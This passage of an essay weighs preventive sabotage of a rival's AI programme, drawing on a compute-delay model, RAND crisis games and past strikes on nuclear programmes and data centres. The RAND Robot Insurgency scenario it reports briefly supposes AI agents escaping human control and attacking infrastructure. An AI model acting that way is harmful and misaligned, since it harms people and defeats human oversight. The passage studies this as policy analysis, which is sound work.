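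They also argue that a country which hardens its data centres and refuses to negotiate, even after repeated warnings, has given ample proof of hostile intentions. But a peaceful government would also want to protect its data centres after an influential American think tank had discussed bombing them, and it might refuse to negotiate under attack. If almost any government would react this way, the reaction is poor evidence of a bid for dominance.

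In the worst case, each side's fear of being attacked gives the other more reason to attack. Arnold imagines a government that expects its rival to attack if the rival thinks the government is close to superintelligence, and so concludes that it should attack first. The same reasoning can seem convincing to the rival, even if neither side wants a war or is close to superintelligence.

Some of the theory's critics at RAND have proposed ways to reduce that fear. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests that mutual restraint, assurances and resilience could replace threats of preventive war. Mueller argues that deterrence should include making peace more attractive, because a government that thinks peace will ruin it may choose war, as Japan did when it attacked the United States in 1941. In the example of the two prizes, this means raising the value of next year's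 share as well as the losses from war. Rewards also face the commitment problem, because the stronger side can stop providing them, but inspections and shared technology that begin immediately require less trust than promises about the distant future.

Resilience doesn't depend on promises. Frelinger and Mueller based their AGI Rideout strategy partly on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as submarines, which gave each side less reason to fear a surprise attack. A country that could survive the loss of several data centres would have less need to threaten anyone who might attack them, and it wouldn't have to know exactly how close its rival was to AGI. But its rival might see some of these preparations as cover for a bid for dominance, so even a defensive strategy would work better if the two governments explained to each other what they were building.

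## Simulations of sabotage and of a Chinese breakthrough

No government is known to have attacked another country's frontier AI programme to slow it down, so estimates of what such an attack would achieve come from simulations. Some calculate how quickly a country could recover from losing its chips. In others, officials and analysts act out a crisis.

### How long a loss of compute would delay a country

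In a computer model published in 2026, even a country that loses most of its compute reaches a milestone such as superintelligence only about one to five years later than it otherwise would. The model uses an estimate of the effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) needed to reach that milestone.

The model then projects how much compute the United States and China will have. It takes global growth from a published forecast and each country's share mainly from Epoch AI's data. China's share of the world's compute starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, because the author assumes that Washington will have partly cut off China's access to imported, smuggled and rented compute. Further equations link compute to better algorithms, since researchers with more chips can run more experiments and put more AI systems to work on research.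 The author then removes some of the compute and compares the date of the milestone with the date if none had been removed.

The result depends most on how fast the country replaces lost compute. A single loss of even 90% causes very little delay if new chips keep arriving, because each year's additions are larger than the last. In an invented example, a country has 100 units of compute and expects to have 300 in a year. If it loses 90 units but the 200 new ones arrive on schedule, it ends the year with 210, which is 70% of what it had planned and more than twice what it had before the attack. If no new chips arrive, it ends with 10.

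All the long delays in the model depend on holding back replacements. Even then, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never causes a delay of more than three years. In the model, the government also pays whatever it takes to keep to the original building schedule. Private investors and insurers might refuse to back data centres in a country under attack, so the delay would be longer if the state did not step in. Beijing probably would, but money alone might not be enough, since Chinese companies still rely heavily on foreign chips.

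A government can also recover by taking over the surviving compute and giving it to its best lab. In the model, the state gives that lab nine-tenths of what is left, and of everything built later, for use only in research. Suppose the lab had 20% of the country's compute (an invented figure) and spent 37% of its share on serving customers, the model's starting value. That left 12.6% of the national total for research. After the country loses 90% of its compute, the lab receives nine-tenths of the remaining 10%, or 9% of the old total, so its research compute falls by less than a third.

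If the country lost 80% of its compute, the same lab would get 18% of the old total and end up with more research compute than it had before. In the model, some of the milder attacks also speed up the project they were meant to delay.

This may be too optimistic about the takeover, which the author places in the same month as the attack. Chips in scattered data centres do not work together as well as chips in one building, and companies would lose AI services they depended on. If Beijing had pooled its chips before an attack, as CSIS expects, it would also gain less from pooling them afterwards.

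### Checking the delay with a formula

A simple formula gives a rough check on these figures. Let *s* be the share of compute a country loses, and suppose it rebuilds nothing. Better algorithms multiply its effective compute by *k* every year. It returns to its former level when (1 − *s*) × *k*^*t* = 1, which takes

*t* = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(*k*) years

If *s* is 0.9, recovery takes about 2.1 years when *k* is 3 and 1.3 years when *k* is 6. Both fall within the model's range of one to five years, but neither value of *k* is certain.

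The threefold rate is close to an estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months. At those extremes, recovery from a 90% loss would take 1.4 or 3.9 years.

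A sixfold rate is slightly above the top of that interval, so it is better to treat it as an assumption about faster, AI-assisted research than as a measurement. Amodei estimates that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls fourfold a year, a rate that lies in between and gives a recovery time of about 1.7 years.

The formula leaves out new chips and the pooling of old ones, both of which would shorten the recovery. It also treats *k* as fixed, but a lab with a tenth of its former compute would test far fewer ideas for better algorithms. If the loss cut *k* from 3 to 1.5, recovery would take 5.7 years instead of 2.1. Published research from other countries would limit that effect, because the lab could use algorithms discovered elsewhere.

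Returning to the old level of effective compute is also different from catching up with a rival. If the rival's chips and algorithms both improve threefold a year, its effective compute grows ninefold a year, and a hundredfold during the 2.1 years the damaged country needs to recover. For a country that wants only to stay ahead, that growth matters more than the recovery time.

### What the delay would be worth

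A one-year delay is longer than the six or seven months by which Chinese models now trail American ones. If China had taken a lead of similar size, losing a year would put it behind again, provided that American labs kept working at full speed, which Chinese retaliation could prevent.

The same delay is much less useful to someone who thinks that China must never have superintelligence, because China would still develop it eventually. That is also a problem for MAIM, the proposed regime of deterrence by sabotage, if governments expect it to hold for decades. The model's author concludes that a determined state would eventually succeed, and that relying on physical attacks to maintain a permanent stalemate would be very risky.

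The author also doubts that the time gained would be very useful. A country that had just been attacked would probably move its AI work into protected facilities under military control and look for ways to defeat the attacker. It would have less reason to share safety information, or to treat the attacker generously if it won. This is the author's judgement rather than a result of the equations, but it is reasonable, because a year in which both countries are preparing for war is less useful to safety researchers than a year of agreed restraint.

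Interrupting the supply of new chips has the greatest effect early, before most of the compute a project will need exists. By the time a government has good evidence that its rival is close to superintelligence, the rival has already installed much of that compute. Leaders would have to choose between acting early on weak evidence and acting late for a smaller effect. The losses in the model are also so large that an attack causing them would be hard to present as a limited measure.

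The model can show how the delay changes when one assumption changes, which is useful to anyone who supposes that destroying chips ends a programme. Its estimate of the delay in years is much less reliable, because the equations for automated research describe a process that nobody has yet observed in full. The model also counts only compute, so it leaves out the deaths of researchers, stolen or copied weights, and the war that might follow.

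### Officials and analysts in an imagined crisis

RAND has run a series of exercises called Infinite Potential in which players advise the president during a crisis over AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with no preparation. Most of the groups play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level body that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on the crisis, they discuss what to recommend, and the expert then updates them on later events, which have usually made the crisis worse.

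The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that little else in the world has changed. Notetakers record which questions the players argue about, and which plans and capabilities they wish the government had. The scenarios include Cyber Surprise, about a sudden Chinese lead in AI for hacking, and Two Moonshots, about a Chinese rush to build AGI.

Predd and colleagues describe Two Moonshots, a simulation that RAND ran six times. Players first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second half, a leading American AI company announced that it had reached what it considered to be AGI, and asked the government for help.

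The players had to decide how much to believe both claims. The intelligence reports described what the Chinese leadership had decided to do, but did not show that China could do it in a year. The American company had an obvious interest in being believed. Players also disagreed about how much time the government had, partly because they had different ideas of what AGI was.

Players often proposed speeding up American AI by investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving labs access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed more over measures that might help the United States stay ahead but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who expected a first-mover advantage took these measures more seriously and wanted to move faster than the government's normal procedures allow.

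Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were instead willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Everyone had received the same intelligence, so the disagreement came largely from what they already believed about AGI. A president in a real crisis of this kind would probably get conflicting advice for the same reason, and more intelligence about Chinese data centres would not resolve the disagreement. The players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its owner a durable advantage, which is the second premise of the China-lead argument.

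### Mistaking the attacker

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knows who is responsible. In all four runs the players discussed whether China was behind the attack, and their recommendations depended heavily on the answer. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI had escaped human control, they thought the United States would urgently need China's help to stop it spreading.

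A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents had acted on their own. A government that had already moved against China would have antagonised the country whose help it most needed. The players also told RAND that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. If Chinese leaders reason similarly, sabotage that Washington intended to be small and deniable could look to them like the start of a larger attack. This is a guess about Beijing, however, because the exercise was designed with only American policymakers in mind.

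In a different scenario, from RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China stirs up American anger over lost jobs and unsafe AI, then escalates to physical attacks on American AI infrastructure. RAND ran the scenario seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond, and diplomatic, economic and cyber responses seemed likely to fall short.

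This is some evidence that deniable sabotage can work for a while, because the victim loses time arguing about who did it. It is also a reason to fear such sabotage, because players who found the milder responses inadequate asked for more options and clear strategies for escalation. Americans who support covert action against Chinese labs should expect Chinese officials to ask for the same.

RAND has since developed Breakwater, a game that deals directly with intervention. Players compete in an AI race and can attack each other's programmes. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces the game, which the researchers are using to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more stable. RAND presents what it has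 learned from the early games as initial observations and hypotheses, and a few plays of a new game can't support much more than that.

### Why an exercise is not a forecast

The players in Two Moonshots faced a Chinese crash programme six times out of six because RAND had written one into the scenario. That frequency is no evidence about what Beijing will do. The chance of an American attack in such a crisis is

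chance of the crisis × chance of an attack if the crisis happens

An exercise can help estimate only how likely a president is to attack in a given crisis, not how likely the crisis is. If half of all presidents would attack, but the crisis has a 2% chance of happening, the chance of an attack by that route is 1%. To estimate the 2%, a forecaster would have to look at Chinese budgets, chips and policy.

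Playing the game may even make players worse at estimating how likely a Chinese breakthrough is. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than did those who had imagined a Ford victory. An official who has spent two hours responding to a Chinese breakthrough may likewise come to think one more likely, without having learned anything new about China.

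Exercises are also imperfect evidence about the second number. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency groups, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. Only one group consisted entirely of officials. RAND deliberately invited people who worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, so they may take AGI more seriously than a typical cabinet would. The players didn't have to answer to voters or order an attack that would really kill people, which may make them bolder than real leaders, though they may also be more cautious when colleagues are watching.

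RAND's researchers plan to look for trends once they have run each scenario often enough, and RAND does not claim that a few runs can identify the best policy. Rich Girven, who has written about the series, describes AGI policy as "still largely speculative" and the exercises as a way to give the field structured feedback. They seem well suited to that purpose. If a player asks who has the authority to shut down a data centre and nobody knows, the exercise has exposed a real gap in the government's plans, even if the scenario never happens.

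Researchers can learn more about cause and effect by running a war game many times and changing one thing. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) did this with 580 players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They gave some teams a cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command system, and gave some a weakness in their own system. Fear of their own weakness did not make teams rush to use nuclear weapons. Overconfidence in their cyber weapon was more dangerous, because it encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces.

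A similar study of AI sabotage could present every team with the same Chinese programme but vary how sure the intelligence agencies were about it, or how long they said an attack would delay it. If teams attacked about as often when told the delay would be six months as when told it would be five years, estimates like those of the compute model would have little influence on the decision.

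## What past cyber and military attacks achieved

Since the Second World War, governments have bombed and sabotaged nuclear programmes to keep enemies from getting nuclear weapons. These attacks are the closest historical match for an attack on a rival's AI. They provide a rough test of the third and fourth premises, that the measure would work and that it would do less harm than it prevented. In some older cases, historians can also compare what the attackers believed with what the target's scientists later said.

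### American plans to attack China's nuclear programme

The United States has considered a preventive attack on a Chinese weapons programme before. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected China's first nuclear test to be the "worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace what his officials planned in response. The head of the American arms control agency remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities, since China had "only got a couple".

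China had more than a couple of nuclear facilities, and American analysts misunderstood the ones they knew about. A bomb needs either plutonium, which comes from a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which comes from an enrichment plant. The CIA assumed China would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had, and mistook a plant at Baotou for the reactor. Baotou made a uranium compound for the enrichment process. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou might never be finished, but by mid-January 1964 it had produced its first satisfactory bomb material.

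In April 1964 Robert Johnson compared four ways of attacking the Chinese plants. American bombers would need too many sorties to destroy them completely. Taiwan could not mount an air raid alone, and the United States could not convincingly hide its help. Washington had no suitable agents inside China. That left air-dropping a 100-man sabotage team from Taiwan, which could badly damage a plant but not destroy it completely. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already planned a conventional air attack, but it required so many sorties that they suggested looking into a nuclear one.

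Robert Johnson estimated that a successful attack would set China back perhaps four or five years. He expected China to start again, probably underground and with better air defences, and thought it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. He also warned that the Americans might not have found all the targets. He was right to worry. He thought a sabotage team could conceivably destroy the plant at Baotou, but by the month he finished his study, Chinese engineers had already made the first nuclear components for the bomb.

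His earlier work on the consequences of a Chinese bomb probably mattered as much as his doubts about the attack. He had argued in 1963 that a bomb would not change the military balance in Asia, because American forces could strike China while China could not strike the United States. That amounts to rejecting the second premise of the China-lead argument, so he had little reason to take the risks involved in the third and fourth.

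Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, also wanted the Soviet Union as a partner, but Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest when Kennedy's envoy raised the subject in Moscow in July 1963. On 15 September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a nuclear weapon than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he approved their decision that day. He was campaigning on a promise of peace and did not want the war in Vietnam to become a war with China. On 25 September the Soviet ambassador refused to discuss joint action.

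The CIA misjudged the timing until the day before the test. In August its analysts saw a tower at the test site in satellite photographs, but predicted that China would not test before the end of the year because they thought it had too little plutonium. On 15 October the agency's scientists revised this to some time in the next six to eight months. China tested a uranium bomb the next day. A president who waited for solid evidence that the weapon was nearly ready would have acted too late.

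After the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not launch the campaign of aggression that Kennedy had feared. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. That seems right, although nobody can know how China would have behaved after an attack. Advocates of an attack also hoped to remove India's reason for building a bomb, and their concern was justified, since India tested one in 1974 and Pakistan followed in 1998. But if an attack had delayed China by four or five years, China would still have had a bomb by about 1969, and India would probably have faced the same decision a little later.

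The 1964 precedent is less reassuring to someone who thinks AGI could disarm a rival. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons at the time and could tolerate China acquiring a few. Advocates of an attack on Chinese AI fear a technology that would make the American arsenal useless. The events of 1964 are no guide to whether AGI could do that, but they are good evidence of how easily a government can misidentify the critical building in a secretive Chinese programme.

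### Osirak, 1981

Israel has attacked more nuclear reactors than any other country. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli jets destroyed a French-built reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. The raid lasted less than two minutes, and no Israelis died. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later claimed it had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years.

Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, disputes that the raid substantially delayed Iraq's nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb and had publicly called buying the reactor a first step towards one, but experts disagreed widely about how much plutonium the reactor could make. The CIA estimated 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even a very sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. Iraq could have made that much every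 seven or eight months by the Israeli estimate, but would have needed five years by the CIA's.

All those estimates assumed that nobody stopped the Iraqis. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, with French technicians constantly present and international inspectors visiting regularly. It would also have used far more fuel than normal research, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have cut it off. Reiter therefore thinks that inspections and control of the fuel would probably have kept Iraq from making a bomb at Osirak even without an attack.

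After the raid on Osirak, Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist from imprisonment and told him to build a bomb in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium elsewhere.

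Reiter credits Jeremy Tamsett with the best case for the raid. Tamsett points out that Iraq had to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved extremely difficult, and still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumed the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate. He adds that by 1991 Iraq had not solved several bomb design problems, which it would have faced with either material.

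Braut-Hegghammer used newer Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also set off a covert weapons programme. By her account, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. Reiter, unlike her, holds that Iraq already had a weapons programme in 1981, but both conclude that the raid strengthened Iraq's commitment.

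Iraq never built a nuclear weapon, because it invaded Kuwait, lost the war that followed and had to accept intrusive inspections. Israel could not have counted on any of this when it bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, the raid might now be the standard example of an attack that backfired.

Covert sabotage had not stopped the programme either. In April 1979 Israeli agents used explosives to damage the reactor's cores at a factory in La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, and Israel may also have been behind the murders of three engineers working for the programme. Two years later it still decided it had to bomb the reactor. Anyone who supports covert sabotage of Chinese AI as an alternative to air strikes should consider what Washington would do if the sabotage delayed China by only two years.

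### Syria, 2007

The Israeli attack on Syria is the strongest case for a preventive strike. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor. American intelligence officials later said it was a reactor, built with North Korean help and close to completion. They were much less confident that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. Israel had asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site, but he had refused and suggested diplomacy.

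Syria did not retaliate. It denied that the building had been a reactor, cleared away the ruins and built something else there. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until 2018, partly so that President Bashar al-Assad could ignore it without humiliation. The two governments could pretend that very little had happened because the site was remote and secret. An attack on a cloud data centre would be very hard to hide, because customers would notice within minutes that it had stopped working.

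Syria is not known to have tried to build another reactor. *The Begin Doctrine*, an analysis by the Israeli think tank INSS, concludes that the attacks on Iraq and Syria delayed both programmes for much longer than technical setbacks would have. But a civil war began in Syria less than four years after the strike and would have disrupted any nuclear programme. Supporters of the strike reply that without it, Islamic State might have captured a reactor when it later took the area. INSS also cautions that Israel's enemies learned from both attacks and built targets that were harder to attack.

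### Which programmes states attack

Iraq and Syria were unusually convenient targets, since each had a single known reactor and no nuclear weapons. In a 2010 study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for broader patterns in the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons.

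Their statistical analysis found that such attacks, or serious plans for them, were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the target had a highly autocratic government, or when the two had sharply different foreign policy interests. The United States and China meet all three conditions, because they fought in Korea, China is a one-party state, and they disagree on much of foreign policy. The study therefore gives some reason to expect that an American president would at least consider striking a Chinese project that looked threatening enough.

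But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied why governments consider attacks, not whether attacks work. Their sample also leaves out countries that already had nuclear weapons, and China has them. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* calls attacks on nuclear facilities relatively rare. Governments presumably carry out only the attacks that look most promising, so past attacks should have a better record than an attack on a large, nuclear-armed country would.

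The record of past attacks is mixed. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, warns that air strikes may stop a nuclear programme for a while, then drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

### Iran since June 2025

The most recent case is Iran, whose nuclear programme was a harder target than Iraq's or Syria's because it was bigger, older and partly underground. Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against it on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined with bombs designed for buried targets.

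The attackers knew a great deal about Iran's nuclear programme before the strikes. International inspectors had regular access to Iran's uranium enrichment sites and calculated that the country had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% suitable for a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* finds no sign in the public statements of American or Israeli intelligence that Iran had recently decided to build a weapon. Iran still had several steps to take before it had one, so the strikes were preventive.

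They did enormous damage. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), considered it "extremely unlikely" that centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, had survived at the three main sites, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*. But officials could not agree on how much time the strikes had bought. Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* collected the estimates from the following weeks:

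| Source | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" before Iran could build nuclear weapons |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | "Years" to rebuild the three main sites |
| Pentagon | One to two years |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA | "Matter of months" before Iran could resume enrichment |

Some of these estimates are compatible, since Iran could restart a few centrifuges within months and still need years to rebuild its plants. The attackers also had an interest in claiming success, and Grossi had an interest in getting his inspectors back in.

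Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked again. President Trump and Prime Minister Netanyahu repeatedly said that destroying the nuclear programme was one of their main aims, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear programme* reports that two months into that war, American intelligence agencies still thought Iran would need about a year to build a bomb, as they had the previous summer. The second campaign had apparently added almost nothing to the delay from the first.

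The Algemeiner's *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (2026) gives the more favourable view. The report it describes used satellite images to argue that Iran was unlikely to complete a weapon even within one or two years, whereas before June 2025 it could probably have done so in under six months. Both assessments could be right, since one concerns the time Iran would need and the other its chance of success. Spencer Faragasso, an analyst quoted in Arab News' *Iran nuclear program ‘set back’ but not wiped out*, thinks the setback is substantial but not permanent.

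The enriched uranium is the biggest problem left. Grossi said in March 2026 that he believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched material was in tunnels at Isfahan. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* reports that American intelligence agencies think Iranians can still reach it through a narrow entrance. It also reports a new underground complex at Natanz.

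The attacks on Iran destroyed most of its known enrichment machines, but the attackers lost their best way of finding out about the rest, because inspectors can no longer check. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal inspections had become "legally untenable" because of threats and attacks, according to JNS's *IAEA unable to verify Iran halted enrichment after war*. By November the agency still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit the plant the next day, but the bombing began that morning.

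Iran's retaliation also grew. In June 2025 it fired missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and then at an American base in Qatar after giving warning. In 2026 it attacked Gulf states that hosted American forces and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a route for much of the world's oil. Iran did this without nuclear weapons and against much stronger opponents, so it is unclear why China would be more restrained after a strike on its data centres.

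### Stuxnet and retaliation for cyberattacks

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, is the obvious test of Stokes's suggestion that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has admitted responsibility. The worm was meant to break centrifuges in a way that Iranian engineers would blame on faulty equipment. Analysts estimate from inspection reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010.

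American officials told reporters that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics note that Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept growing in 2010, which suggests a much shorter delay. The worm also spread to tens of thousands of computers unrelated to Natanz, and outside experts discovered it in June 2010. Once the Iranians knew that someone was sabotaging their equipment, the same method was far less likely to work again.

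Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, so the case partly supports Stokes. But hackers working for Iran later disrupted the websites of dozens of American banks, according to an American indictment. In August 2012 a virus wiped some 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and American officials blamed Iran. Iran had other grievances by then, including sanctions on its oil and banks, so it is hard to say how far these attacks were a response to Stuxnet.

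Another act of sabotage, in April 2021, cut off power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel. Reports differ on whether the saboteurs used hacking, explosives or both. Iran responded within days by starting to enrich uranium to 60%, its highest level yet. The sabotage may have slowed enrichment, but Iran's response brought it closer to a bomb. That response also helped to bring on a war in 2025, when Iran's stock of 60% uranium was one of the main justifications for bombing the country.

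Governments have usually responded to cyberattacks with sanctions, criminal charges or cyberattacks of their own. Russian hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for a few hours in December 2015. In 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, malicious software that disabled computers at companies around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. The United States responded with sanctions and charges against the hackers. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes and approved a cyberattack instead, evidently because he thought it was less likely to start a war.

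Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found that only 20 had used cyberattacks on each other, mostly with limited effects. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found Americans less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that did the same damage. Chinese leaders might see that choice differently.

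China's behaviour offers a little evidence of how it responds to cyberattacks. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three American intelligence officers, accused them of hacking computers connected with the Asian Winter Games, and offered a reward for help in catching them. The response was mild, but so was the alleged offence, and China has more forceful options. American agencies warned in 2024 that Chinese hackers had got into the networks of American power, water and transport companies, apparently to be able to disrupt those services in a crisis.

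Stokes is therefore probably right about operations on the scale of Stuxnet, but these have caused only modest delays. In the simulations of lost compute, the delay reached a year or more only when a country lost most of its computing power and also struggled to replace it. No known cyberattack has done that much damage to a major power, so there is no record of how one would respond. A saboteur can be fairly confident of avoiding large-scale retaliation or of causing a long delay, but the evidence gives little reason to expect both.

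### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, a few days into the second campaign against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider. Drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a site in Bahrain. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region.

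AWS divides its regions into "availability zones", each with one or more data centres, so that customers can carry on if one zone fails. The UAE region had three zones, and the attack put two out of action. Much of the damage was indirect. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from putting out fires in its first statement, quoted in Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Cooling systems later failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

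More attacks followed, and in April the loss of a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. AWS expected repairs to take several months, and the chip shortage threatened to slow them. In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that most customers had already moved to other regions. AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised no further update on Bahrain before early 2027.

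Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported the enemy's "military and intelligence activities". The claim had some basis. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the American military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. But nobody outside the American government knows whether the strikes interrupted any military work.

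These attacks show that data centres are physically vulnerable. A few drones, far cheaper than the buildings they hit, caused damage that one of the world's richest companies had not repaired six months later. Winter-Levy points out that an attacker can shut down a data centre without hitting the chips, by destroying some of the chillers that keep it cool. Most data centres have fences and guards to keep out intruders on the ground, but these don't stop drones.

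The sites mainly served ordinary cloud customers, so the attacks are much weaker evidence that anyone could stop AI development this way. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, notes that Amazon had committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, almost all of which its builders could still use. Customers could also move their work to Amazon's spare capacity in other countries. A Chinese lab would find that harder, because computing power is scarce in China and American rules now limit what it can rent abroad.

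The target's neighbours learned from the attack, as Iraq did from the attack on Osirak. The UAE is considering spreading out a planned AI complex and putting parts of it underground, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. China has had access to the same news reports, and has more time to prepare for an attack than Iraq had.

### How Chinese data centres differ

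Chinese AI would be a harder target than any of these in several respects:

| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, 2025 | Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | None | None | None | Hundreds |
| Main targets | One reactor | One reactor | Three main enrichment and conversion sites | Many data centres |
| Hardest equipment to replace | French reactor | North Korean-designed reactor | Centrifuges | Advanced chips |
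| What an attack would leave | Scientists | Little, as far as anyone knows | Enriched uranium and scientists | Copies of models, published research and engineers |

Nuclear weapons do not protect a country from every attack. Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian long-range bombers at several air bases in June 2025, and Russia retaliated with conventional weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting Russia for its survival, so it had less to lose from provoking Russia than the United States would have from provoking China in peacetime.

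In 1969, five years after China tested its first nuclear bomb, the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear sites during border fighting. Historians are unsure whether it meant to attack. China agreed to talks that autumn, which suggests that the threat had some effect. But China also feared that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, so it evacuated leaders from Beijing and put its forces on alert. If China reacted the same way to a threat against its data centres, the risk of a nuclear accident or misunderstanding would rise even without an attack.

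An attacker would also have to find enough of the targets. Suppose, for illustration, that American planners knew the location of 80% of China's AI computing power and destroyed 90% of that. China would still have 28% left. If it gave most of that to its best lab, the lab might have more for research than before the attack, as happened in the simulation after some of the milder losses. Some of the computing power that Chinese companies use is also in Malaysia and other countries that Washington would not want to bomb, though licensing rules can still restrict its use.

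China might be more vulnerable than Iran only in its ability to replace equipment. Iran made its own centrifuges, while Chinese labs still depend heavily on chips they cannot freely buy. Osirak is a better parallel here, because France declined to build Iraq another reactor. To cause a long delay, the United States would have to keep replacement chips out of China or attack the factories in China that make them. There are fewer of these factories than data centres, and they are harder to rebuild, but they also supply chips for phones, cars and much of the Chinese economy. Beijing would have good reason to see an attack on them as the start of a general war.

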